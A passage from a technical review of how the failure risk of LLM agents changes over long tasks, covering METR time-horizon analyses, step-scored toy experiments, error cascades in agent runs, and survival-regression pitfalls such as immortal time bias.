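Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría (2026), *The reliability gap*, which compares the usual 50% horizon with the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. On average across agents, the four-run horizon is 2.33 times shorter in the original release and 2.39 times shorter in the expanded one. Merlet Echavarría treats this as a gap in reliability and does not model the hazard.

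In Zhao's model, the ratio of the two horizons is 4^(1/k), so a constant hazard (k = 1) would make the four-run horizon a quarter as long as the other. The observed ratios imply 1/k values of 0.61 and 0.63, or a k of about 1.6. These 1/k values are close to the median of 0.66 that Zhao found for the expanded release with all tasks included. But both analyses use METR's runs, so any bias in those runs could affect both.

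The unusually high share of unanimous results that Nguyen and Fithian found comes from the same kind of agreement. It shows that runs of one task resemble each other, but it doesn't show whether the hazard rises or falls unless it is compared with the slope of the success curve. Nguyen and Fithian aimed instead to estimate time horizons more accurately. One of their statistical models includes a correlation between an agent's runs on the same task, so that repeated runs do not count as fully independent evidence.

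### Runs that agree for other reasons

The method attributes all agreement between runs to the task, but runs launched together may also share a server fault or another temporary fault. This would make them agree more often than independent runs, and the estimate of k would be too high. In one of Zhao's examples, where the true 1/k is 0.5, a correlation of 0.1 between runs lowers the estimate of 1/k to 0.37.

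Zhao assigns runs to different batches when a gap of at least an hour separates their start times. Pooled over all agents, runs from the same batch agreed about as often as runs from different batches. The estimated extra correlation within a batch was −0.04 in the expanded release and 0.01 in the original one. However, the test would usually miss a true correlation of 0.1. For the five strong agents in the original release, the interval for the extra correlation runs from −0.43 to 0.82, which is almost uninformative.

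Using pairs of runs from different batches removes the effect of correlation within a batch, but not of any correlation across batches. That correlation would have to be large to overturn the findings. To move a strong agent's estimate to 1, it would have to be at least 0.57 in the original release and at least 0.26 in the expanded one. Shared server faults seem unlikely to produce correlations that large between runs launched at different times.

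### Which tasks enter the analysis

A task needs at least two runs to contribute a pair. If METR reran tasks partly because of their difficulty or earlier results, the tasks in the analysis could differ from the rest, and the difference could vary with task length. Zhao gives two examples in which the true 1/k is 1. The estimate is 1.14 when tasks likely to end in failure are more likely to enter the analysis, and 1.73 when tasks likely to end in success are. Both errors would hide a rising hazard, but another kind of selection could exaggerate one. An analyst could not tell which had happened from the outcomes alone and would need to know why METR repeated each task.

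Tasks that every agent solves or that none does contain much of the information about how widely difficulty varies, even though they don't help to rank agents. In another example with a true value of 1, dropping them raises the estimate to 1.69. In simulations that Zhao based on METR's data, dropping them raised it by between 0.15 and 0.32. Zhao reports results without these tasks for comparison but does not count them as evidence.

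Even with no selection, the mix of tasks may change with length. If short tasks come mainly from one source and long tasks from another, pooling them can raise or lower the estimate. In two of Zhao's examples, pooling gives estimates of 0.70 and 0.32 when the true value is 0.5.

Different kinds of task can respond differently to length. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks, with three runs of each. The average partial-credit score on software engineering fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. On document processing it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so they may differ less from one another in this respect, but the difference between timed and estimated tasks makes it a serious possibility that the mix of tasks changes with length.

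### Errors in human times

If each recorded human time is the true time plus a random error, the estimated shift is too large, which makes a rising hazard harder to detect. Zhao calculates that errors of the size METR found would inflate 1/k by about 6% for a task with one timed human attempt and about 11% for a task whose time was estimated.

Zhao then applies METR's correction for noise in the human times, which lowers the median 1/k for the strong agents from 0.39 to 0.34 in the original release and from 0.52 to 0.43 in the expanded one. If the correction is right, the uncorrected estimates understate the rise.

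The correction would overshoot if, for instance, a researcher gave the same round figure to a whole class of tasks, so that the true times scattered around the recorded one. Such errors do not affect the shift, but the correction would still lower the estimate. Neither kind of timing error would make the hazard appear to rise. Timing errors also do not easily explain why the estimates move towards one when the analysis drops the estimated times, since removing these noisier times should have the opposite effect.

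### The assumed curve and the number of intervals

All these estimates assume that the success rate falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer. Zhao also tried allowing any decreasing curve, but every resulting interval included 1 and was too wide to be useful. So in practice, the argument that does not use the Weibull formula still depends on the logistic curve.

Three runs of the same task allow a partial check of the model. Under the model, the curve for three successes should be the single-run curve shifted by log₂3/k, or about 1.58/k, so the estimate of 1/k from three runs should match the estimate from two. The two estimates differed significantly for 5 of 20 agents in the expanded release and 3 of 31 in the original one. Chance alone would produce a significant difference for about one agent in 20. The model therefore seems to describe some agents poorly, though only one of the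 15 estimates for strong agents failed the check.

The number of intervals below one can also make the result look more certain than it is. Zhao did not correct for testing many agents in many ways, and the hundreds of intervals come from overlapping data, so they are not separate tests. Even the five out of five in the original release is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the five agents attempted largely the same tasks, and a few odd tasks could shift all five estimates together.

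### Rising risk or harder tasks

If k really is above 1 for the strongest agents, there are two possible explanations, and METR's data fit both. One is that the hazard rises as an agent works through a long task, perhaps because earlier mistakes make later steps riskier. This assumes that the first hour of a long task is like a complete one-hour task. The other, which Zhao offers, is that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it.

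The second reading does not require the agent to change during a run. For example, if the number of steps grows with the square of human time, the method would give a k of 2 for an agent whose hazard per step is constant.

Missing skills could have an even stronger effect. An agent might always complete a task if it has the necessary skills and never complete it otherwise. If longer tasks require more skills, its success rate would fall with task length, but repeated runs of the same task would always have the same outcome. The estimated 1/k would then be zero, the value for an infinitely steep rise in hazard, even though the agent does not deteriorate as it runs. This example breaks the model's assumption that the spread of frailty is the same at every task length, but METR's data cannot show whether that assumption holds.

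Real agents partly resemble this one, since in most of the sets of repeated runs that Nguyen and Fithian examined, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. Strong agents may therefore have high values of k because long tasks more often contain obstacles that a given agent consistently fails to overcome. Replacing the agent with a fresh copy halfway through would not remove such an obstacle.

To tell these interpretations apart, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, where each shorter version is the beginning of the next longer one. Experimenters could also insert errors into some runs to test whether an agent's own mistakes make later failures more likely.

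## Experiments that score every step of a run

METR's data record how each run ended but not where it went wrong. Other experiments use tasks in which every step has a known right answer, so researchers can see when the first error occurs and directly measure the hazard (the chance of a first error at each step, given none so far). The steps are usually trivial, such as adding a number to a running total, and many of the models are small or old. Accuracy often falls as a run goes on, but much of the fall occurs because early errors lead to more errors or because the steps get harder. Both can happen without the length of the run itself making the agent worse.

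### First errors and average accuracy

The task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* is to look up numbers and add them. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. Each turn names one word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total and reply with the new total, without writing out any reasoning.

The paper scores the answers in two ways. Task accuracy at turn t is the share of runs with no error up to that turn. It is the survival curve S(t) for a first error, and only this measure gives the hazard of a first error. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is correct, even if the previous total was wrong. If a model wrongly reports 57 and then correctly adds 10 to get 67, turn accuracy counts the first of these turns as wrong and the second as right.

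Turn accuracy averages over all runs, including those that already contain an error. If one error makes later ones more likely, turn accuracy falls as errors build up, even if a run with no errors so far has the same chance of making its first one at every turn.

The main experiment used seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That requires an average hazard of at least 4.5% per turn, which is probably higher than its hazard on the first turn. However, the first turn is also easier, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to copy a number from the dictionary.

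Turn accuracy kept falling after that. The models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers directly and had to keep a running total. Combining the lookup with the running total caused most of the decline.

### Planting errors in the history

To find out why turn accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history is entirely correct, the error rate at turn 100 is the hazard at that turn, meaning the chance that a run with no earlier errors makes its first one there. This is a cleaner measure than following only the runs that reach turn 100 without an error, because those runs tend to have easier numbers.

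With a correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard had risen. The paper attributes this to the longer context, but the running total is also typically in the hundreds by then, which may make the additions harder. Larger models lost less accuracy. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were still almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct.

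When the history contained errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell for the large models too, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. The paper suggests this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. In reasoning mode, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them aim for the right answer rather than a likely continuation. The program also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped them treat each turn independently. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner.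 Rechecking made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made mistakes in the recheck.

Earlier errors can still mislead newer models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on the same problems with and without wrong answers earlier in the conversation, using 50 attempts per problem. When the conversation included two of the model's own wrong answers, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. A low correlation means a model may fail problems it otherwise solves reliably, but it doesn't measure how much average accuracy falls.

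*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) argues against applying planted-error results to agents, because the tests have no environment and so cannot separate the record of an error from its consequences. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the file is still missing after the record is corrected. The lookup task therefore shows that a record of errors can be harmful, but not how many of an agent's later failures come from the record.

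### A 400-step ledger

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed a model for longer and scored different kinds of error separately. The model receives 400 records, one per message, each with a four-character code, two integers and a random token. It must reply to each with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copy of the token. If the code has appeared before, the model must instead give the count and then report a duplicate. The model's answers, including the wrong ones, stay in its history.

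Serval ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reasoning turned off on 20 different ledgers and repeated the experiment on a second machine. The prompt never exceeded 24,401 tokens, well under the 40,960 allowed, so truncation did not affect the results.

The three skills behaved differently:

- **Recognizing duplicates.** The hazard of a first error rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 (7 errors in 3,713 steps at risk) to 0.011 afterwards (12 in 1,063). On the second machine, it rose from 0.0016 to 0.011.
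- **Keeping count.** The model made no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine.
- **Processing the current record.** The hazard of getting the code or the sum wrong stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049 on the first machine, with no clear trend. Counting all such errors, the rate after step 200 was 1.3 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 2.3, so a moderate rise is possible.

Serval chose step 200 as the dividing line after looking at three of the 20 ledgers. The hazard of duplicate errors also rose in the other 17, from 0.0022 to 0.012.

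Taken alone, the first result looks like wear-out. But the design makes the duplicate task harder as the run goes on. Serval repeated codes after gaps of 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps, and a code can't reappear after 300 steps until the run is at least that old. The errors on the first machine show how much this matters:

| Type of error | Before step 200 | After step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a repeat from 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
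| Missed a repeat from 150 steps earlier | – | 20 of 80 |
| Missed a repeat from 300 steps earlier | – | 8 of 80 |
| Reported a new code as a repeat | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

At the same short gaps, the model was no worse late in the run than early on. Long gaps account for most of the late misses. False alarms, which don't depend on the gap, rose from 1 to 39, but the model had far more old codes to confuse with a new one at step 350 than at step 50. Run age, prompt length and the number of codes all rise together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

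Earlier errors do not seem to explain the rise. Serval recounted the duplicate errors using only steps with no previous error of any kind. On the first machine, their rate still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. This is only weak evidence against self-conditioning, because it rests on eight errors.

Larger models had a much lower hazard of duplicate errors. After step 173, it was 0.013 per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.0016 for the 14-billion and 0.00046 for the 32-billion. The two larger models made too few of these errors to show whether their hazard rose during the run. When errors of any kind count as failures, 5 of the 32-billion model's 20 runs failed within 25 steps and 6 never failed, while only 2 of the 8-billion model's runs did either. This difference remained significant under only the weaker of Serval's two corrections for multiple tests. If it holds up, early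 failures matter more for the larger model.

### Inserted text, a corrupted counter and reminders

The counter never failed in ordinary runs, but it was easy to break. Serval inserted a block of text before each message and removed it before the next, so the blocks did not build up in the history. A block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes broke the counter in all 20 runs on each machine. A list of the codes already seen also broke the counter in all 20 runs, although it reduced duplicate errors on the second machine to about a quarter of their usual rate. Repeating the rules broke the counter in 6 of 8 runs, and every one of these runs had a duplicate error within 25 steps.

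Prompt length cannot explain these failures by itself. At step 100, the irrelevant block increased the median prompt length from about 5,860 to 6,668 tokens. Ordinary runs passed that length soon after step 100 and continued to step 400 without a counter error. The list of seen codes was shorter than the irrelevant block, but the counter failed earlier with it, at a median of step 18 rather than step 114.

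Serval suspected that the list did more damage because its codes were relevant. A follow-up replaced them with made-up codes in the same format. The counter failed within 200 steps in 19 of 20 runs, the same number as with the real list. This result did not support Serval's suspicion, though the comparison was too imprecise to show that the two lists were equally harmful.

Unlike the counter, the model's processing of the current record stayed about as good as before. With the irrelevant block, the error rate was 0.96 times the ordinary rate on the first machine and 0.75 times on the second, and both intervals included 1.

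In these runs, average accuracy could be low even when the hazard of a first error was low, because one uncorrected error makes every later count wrong. With the irrelevant block on the second machine, the hazard of a first counter error was only 0.0071 per step, but 63% of all lines had the wrong count. A constant hazard of 0.0071 with no recovery would make about 67% of lines wrong over 400 steps, so the high share of wrong lines doesn't require the hazard to rise.

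Serval tested this persistence by changing one of the model's own counts, at about step 100, to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. In another 20 runs, each later message included a reminder of the last correct count, and the model returned to the right number within two steps every time.

A harder test kept the irrelevant block before every message for 200 steps and compared several kinds of added text:

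| Text added to the irrelevant block | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Correct count, before every message from the second on | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Correct count, once, just after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The correct count and the neutral text added the same number of tokens, so the reminder worked because of its content or wording. Of the 15 runs that received a single reminder, 4 stayed correct to the end, 4 recovered for at least five steps before failing again, and 5 never recovered. One recovered only briefly, and the last failed too late to judge. Serval's program calculated the true count for each reminder, and a real agent may have no way to get that count.

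### Longer problems of the same kind

Researchers can also test for wear-out by giving a model separate problems that differ only in length. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, used three such tasks: replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, adding two long integers, and multiplying strings of operators from quantum mechanics. They tested leading 2025 models without tools, typically on 100 problems of each length, and counted an answer as correct only if every position was right.

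If the chance of error were the same at each position, accuracy would fall exponentially with length. It fell more sharply than that for all 19 combinations of model and task. A curve with the same form as the Weibull survival curve fitted best in 14 cases, among those the researchers tried. If all 19 curves had that form, the sharpness of the falls would imply a shape parameter k between about 1.3 and 3.

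Accuracy fell to 50% at lengths between 7 and 344 positions, depending on the model and task. When the task was to replace letters from a 13-letter alphabet, Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 50% at 16 letters and GPT-5's at 167. These problems fill a tiny part of a context window, so the drop in accuracy cannot be caused by running out of room.

A k above 1 would mean a rising hazard if the first 50 letters of a 100-letter problem were like a complete 50-letter problem. This prefix assumption is easier to accept here than for METR's tasks because the work is the same throughout. But the input is longer from the start, which could make even the first letter harder. Hou and colleagues' preferred formula makes the error rate depend on the problem's total length, not on the position within the answer. Under that formula, the error rate could be the same at every position in a long answer but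 higher than in a short answer.

They also split the operator problems into parts and prompted the model separately for each. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this raised the length at which accuracy fell to 50% from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The gain fits either explanation, since each part has both a shorter input and a shorter answer. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to count first errors by position within answers of the same length.

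*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports a similar decline on an even simpler task, copying strings of 0s and 1s. Every model's accuracy fell as the strings grew from 128 to about 4,000 characters. At a fixed length, accuracy also fell as the strings became more repetitive, so length is not the only factor. Many similar passages make it harder for a model to track its position in the string, and a growing list of old codes may have had a similar effect on Qwen3-8B.

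### Risks that peak at particular steps

A hazard can also be high at some steps and low at others, with no steady trend. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* has the largest sample, 84,540 runs of a task based on the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on delayed rewards. At each of 20 steps, the agent can eat one marshmallow, which ends the run, or wait. If it waits through all 20 steps, it gets two. The eight models are mostly small or dated, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

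About one agent in six ate the marshmallow early. The hazard was 6.2% at the first step and averaged about 0.7% over the other 19. The shape depended on the model:

- **Nearly flat:** GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low hazard throughout.
- **Early peak:** Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 mostly failed in the first few steps.
- **Two peaks:** Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise in roughly the last six steps.

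The paper is inconsistent about Qwen3-235B, which it places in both of the first two groups.

Part of the early peak comes from the experiment's design. The researchers gave agents different personas, and the odds of eating at a given step were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. Child agents therefore tended to drop out early, and the agents that remained were more patient on average. Removing the personas flattened the hazard. This is another example of frailty, which cannot produce the late rise if each agent's own hazard is constant.

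The late rise in Llama and Devstral is therefore better evidence of a change during the run, though not necessarily of wear-out. The program told agents how many of the 20 minutes had passed, so they may have been responding to the stated time. Agents that ate late were also more likely to give tiredness as a reason, but the researchers think this probably reflects how people write about waiting, not real depletion. Eating the marshmallow is a choice rather than a mistake, so these hazards may not carry over to errors in ordinary work.

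In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) found risks tied to particular steps in a task with exact answers. An agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, had to compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls, carrying four numbers correctly from each call to the next. If each call had a 1% chance of error, only 14% of runs would succeed. At one provider, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those (62%) were correct.

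Another 71 runs at that provider never produced an answer, and nearly half of these stopped within the first 24 calls. Some were abandoned development runs, so these figures do not give a proper hazard, but they suggest that many failures happened near the start. Pai and Xian traced many of the early stops to servers that removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Without that reasoning, the agent usually failed within 12 to 24 calls, whereas the Qwen3 reasoning models did well on running totals without theirs.

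In seven long runs, one of the later failures was a jump from round 39 of the calculation to round 48, which skipped the second half of a 16-round block. No successful run did this. A hazard curve pooled across runs would show a bump at that point because of the task's structure, not because of how long the agent had been running.

### Errors that breed errors in real work

Real tasks rarely have a single right answer at each step, so scoring the steps requires human judgment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, by agents based on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Kimi. These models are newer than those in most of the toy experiments, though not the strongest available at the end of 2026. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and the software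 and computer-use runs also had labels for every step.

Mistakes clustered. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next more likely. That is plausible, but frailty could explain some of the pattern, because an agent on a task beyond its ability will make many mistakes in a row even if none causes the next. Unlike the planted-error test, these data cannot separate the two explanations.

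Even if the link is entirely causal, it would lower accuracy only early in a run. Suppose these probabilities stay fixed and the first step carries the same risk as a step after a correct one. In software engineering, the share of wrong steps would rise from 3.0% at the first step to 4.7% at the fourth, then level off at 4.8%. In computer use, it would rise from 5.3% to about 11.2% within eight steps. Accuracy would decline for longer only if errors had more lasting effects or something else raised the risk as the run went on.

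Language models judged whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Most late mistakes were therefore consequences of earlier ones, which fits the history hypothesis. But the share could have fallen whether new mistakes became more or less frequent per step.

A run can still succeed after a mistake if the agent recovers. Software agents solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained a mistake, often because a failing test exposed the problem, but computer-use agents did so in only 19%. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 1% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 10% chance of recovering and a 5% chance of failing for good. The hazard of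 irreversible failure is zero at the first step, because a run must be contaminated before it can fail. It rises to about 0.3% by step 20 and then stays level. Raising the chance of recovery to 30% lowers that level to about 0.14%.

In this model, the risk of final failure rises early in the run even though the underlying chances stay constant. An operator could easily mistake this rise for wear-out, but could tell the difference by measuring the hazard of a first error, which stays at 1% throughout.

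Rahman and colleagues found first mistakes at a wide range of steps. This does not show whether the chance of a first mistake stays constant during a run, because fewer runs are still free of mistakes at later steps. The step labels they have released would allow a direct calculation of the share of those remaining runs that make their first mistake at each step. That share could still fall at later steps even if the chance stayed constant within each run, because the runs most prone to mistakes tend to make one early and leave the count.

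## Regression on context size and other quantities that change during a run

Once researchers have marked the step at which each run failed, they can check whether prompt length predicts failure better than the number of steps taken. The standard tool is a hazard regression with time-varying covariates, which uses the current values of quantities that change during a run, such as context fill. It could distinguish the age, context-length and history hypotheses using ordinary logs, but the logs would need to include many failures, and three common features of agent data can make the answer wrong.

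### The regression and its coefficients

The data contain one row for every step of every run, up to the step at which the run fails or ends. For a run on a given task, the model is

ln(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α(t) + β₁·F(t) + β₂·N(t) + β₃·D(t) + β₄·E(t) + u

Here h(t) is the hazard at step t, and the other terms are as follows:

- α(t) is the baseline, which can take a different value in each block of steps and so need not follow a Weibull curve.
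- F(t) is the context fill, in units of 10,000 tokens.
- N(t) is the size of the agent's stored notes, in the same units.
- D(t) is 1 if truncation has begun and 0 if it has not.
- E(t) is the number of errors the agent has already made.
- u is the frailty of the task. Without it, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall, as Zhao showed for success curves.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* used a regression of this form for its marshmallow test, with a separate baseline value for each of the 20 steps. The regression did not include context size, and its other terms were experimental conditions that stayed fixed throughout a run, such as the agent's persona. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes a similar regression that includes an agent's drift and the stress on its resources, but labels its survival curves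 a hypothesis.

That proposal uses the Cox model, which leaves the baseline unspecified. Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026) explain in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model* that the program compares covariate values at each failure. If a run fails at step 200, the program compares its prompt length at that step with those of the other runs that reached it.

When hazards are small, every 10,000 extra tokens multiply the hazard by roughly e^β₁, with everything else in the model held fixed. A β₁ of 0.07 would mean that 100,000 extra tokens about double the hazard. A positive β₂ could mean that long notes preserve mistakes, or that agents take more notes when the work is complicated. A positive β₃ would mean that the hazard jumps once truncation starts removing the agent's oldest history. Since truncation doesn't lengthen the prompt, a jump would suggest that the lost text mattered.

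A positive β₄ would mean that runs with more past errors are more likely to fail. To estimate it, failure must be defined more strictly than as a first error, for example as the error from which a run never recovers, because if the first error counts as failure, E(t) is zero for every run still at risk.

The three hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Baseline α(t) | Context fill, β₁ | Earlier errors, β₄ |
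|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Rises with t | Near zero | Near zero |
| Context length | Level | Positive | Near zero |
| History | Level | Near zero | Positive |

A long prompt might cause an early error that later causes the run to fail. Holding errors fixed would then hide part of the effect of length, so the analyst should fit the model both with and without E(t). If β₁ is positive without E(t) and near zero with it, this could mean either that length caused the errors or that the errors made the prompt longer.

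A rising baseline could also mean that later steps are harder. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose measuring the difficulty of each stage of a task by running the same agent on it from a clean starting point. In their example, an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it starts fresh, so it should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four in only 10% of continuous runs, the extra cumulative hazard of doing the repairs in one run is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. This figure does not identify the cause of the extra failures, but the fresh-start failure rates could enter the regression as known quantities, so that α(t) would show only the excess risk.

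The excess may come from the agent's files rather than its prompt. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of consecutive bug fixes in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when the code contained their own earlier changes. The regression has no term for the state of the files, so this damage would show up in whichever of its terms rises at the same time.

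### Age and context fill rise together

Context fill grows at every step in the append-only agents that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses. If every run added exactly 500 tokens per step, a run's age in steps and its context fill would be the same variable in different units. A hazard that grows by 0.35% with each step would then be indistinguishable from one that doubles with every 100,000 tokens.

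Some runs add text faster than others, so the regression can compare long and short prompts at the same age. But age may still account for most of the variation in fill. If ρ is the correlation between fill and the other terms in the model, the standard error of β₁ is larger by a factor of about 1/√(1 − ρ²) than it would be with no correlation. This factor is 3.2 for a correlation of 0.95 and 7.1 for a correlation of 0.99.

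Suppose that 100,000 extra tokens double the hazard, and that context fill has a standard deviation of 30,000 tokens across the steps at risk. If fill were uncorrelated with the other terms in the regression, about 180 failures would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. If its correlation with them were 0.95, the same chance would require about 1,860 failures. With that correlation, an analyst with 100 failures would probably find no significant effect of fill, but that result would be very weak evidence that fill has no effect.

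The remaining variation is not random either, because an agent whose prompt is unusually long at step 100 may have a larger code base to read or a more complicated bug to fix.

Runs with capped context help to separate age from context fill, but the caps should differ between runs. If all the runs reach the same cap at about the same step, the regression can't distinguish the effect of truncation from a change in the baseline at that step. Assigning the caps at random would be better still, and experiments such as *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* go further by altering the context directly.

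### Failing runs can lengthen their own context

A long prompt may also be a result of failure. Suppose that healthy runs add 500 tokens per step. One run makes a fatal mistake at step 60, with 30,000 tokens in its prompt, and then retries for 40 steps, adding 1,500 tokens of error messages each time. When it visibly fails at step 100, its prompt contains 90,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for a healthy run at that step. A regression that dates the failure to step 100 would associate it with a long context, even though the prompt was a normal length when the mistake happened.

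Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that failed runs were longer in three of its four sets of tasks. Neither result shows that length causes failure, because harder tasks take more steps and agents fail at them more often.

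Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested how much task difficulty matters, using 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on 500 real software bugs. For every agent, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared runs on the same bug, using the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others did not, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs.

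The reversal doesn't show that longer runs are safer, because each agent attempted each bug only once, so the runs on the same bug came from different agents. The more successful agents tended to read more before editing and to spend more steps testing, which may explain why their runs were longer. To control for both agent and task, researchers would need to compare repeated runs of the same agent on the same task.

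Losing context can also make a run longer. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, describes a configuration error that caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail. The agents kept only a short fragment of their history and repeated work they had already done. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limits. A simple comparison in these data could link failure to short contexts and long runs, although the broken summaries caused both.

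Analysts can avoid much of this problem by dating each failure to when its original fault occurred. If they don't know the original fault, they can use the prompt length from some steps earlier, before the agent began to struggle. Wang and colleagues found that symptoms often appear well after the fault, so this gap may need to be long.

Statisticians would call context fill an internal covariate because the agent's own behaviour produces the context. *Understanding the predictive value of continuous markers for censored survival data* points out that the usual formula linking hazard to survival does not work for such covariates. A run has a prompt length at step 300 only if it gets that far. The regression can therefore estimate the risk at the next step from the current prompt, but predicting survival to step 300 also requires a model of how the prompt will grow.

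### Final context size makes long prompts look safe

Some logs record only the size of the context at the end of a run. Grouping runs by this size can make long contexts appear to prevent failure, because a run can only build a long context if it goes a long time without failing.

Suppose that every run has a constant hazard of 0.01 per step, regardless of context size, adds 500 tokens per step and stops after 200 steps if it has not failed. The prompt reaches 50,000 tokens at step 101, and 0.99^100, or 36.6%, of the runs get that far. Every run with a final prompt below 50,000 tokens has failed, compared with 63% of the other runs.

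Dividing failures by steps does not remove the bias if the groups still depend on final size:

| Grouping | Prompt length | Failures | Steps at risk | Failures per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By final size | Under 50,000 tokens | 634 | 26,800 | 0.0237 |
| By final size | 50,000 tokens or more | 232 | 59,800 | 0.0039 |
| By current size | Under 50,000 tokens | 634 | 63,400 | 0.0100 |
| By current size | 50,000 tokens or more | 232 | 23,200 | 0.0100 |

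Grouping runs by final prompt length makes the hazard look six times as high for short prompts as for long ones. The 366 runs that passed 50,000 tokens each spent 100 steps below that length, and this grouping counts those 36,600 steps as long-prompt steps. None of those steps could include a failure, because a run that failed there would have ended up in the short-prompt group. Grouping each step by the prompt length at that step gives the correct hazard of 0.01 for both.

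Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* dates its discovery to the 1970s and notes that it still often appears in published studies. It arises, for example, when researchers count patients as treated from the start of a study, although the patients had to survive long enough to receive the drug. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* gives the general rule that current exposure, not future data, should determine which group a subject belongs to.

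In real logs, completed tasks can bias the result in the other direction. An agent that solves an easy task in 20 steps also ends with a short prompt, so short prompts could look safe. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how many runs succeed early and how many fail early.

Besides using current values, an analyst can take the runs still going at a landmark, such as step 100, group them by their prompt length at that step, and count only later failures. This avoids the bias but ignores everything that happened before the landmark. *The hazard of using the Poisson model* warns that a third method, Poisson regression, assumes a constant event rate. In agent runs, steps with long prompts mostly come late, so if the pooled hazard falls with age because the hardest tasks fail first, a model with a constant baseline would wrongly attribute the fall to the long prompts.

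### Drift in 36,951 conversation turns

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li and colleagues used survival regression to relate changes during a conversation to the risk of failure. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Each conversation began with a question that the model answered correctly. A script then challenged the answer up to eight times, and the conversation counted as failed at the model's first wrong answer. The data contain 36,951 turns.

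Li and colleagues converted each user message into a vector representing its meaning. They measured abrupt drift as one minus the cosine similarity between consecutive messages, and accumulated drift as the running sum of these values. In a Cox model, abrupt drift raised the hazard sharply, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o, while accumulated drift appeared to lower it. They conclude that abrupt shifts in topic are dangerous, but that gradual drift is protective because models adapt to it.

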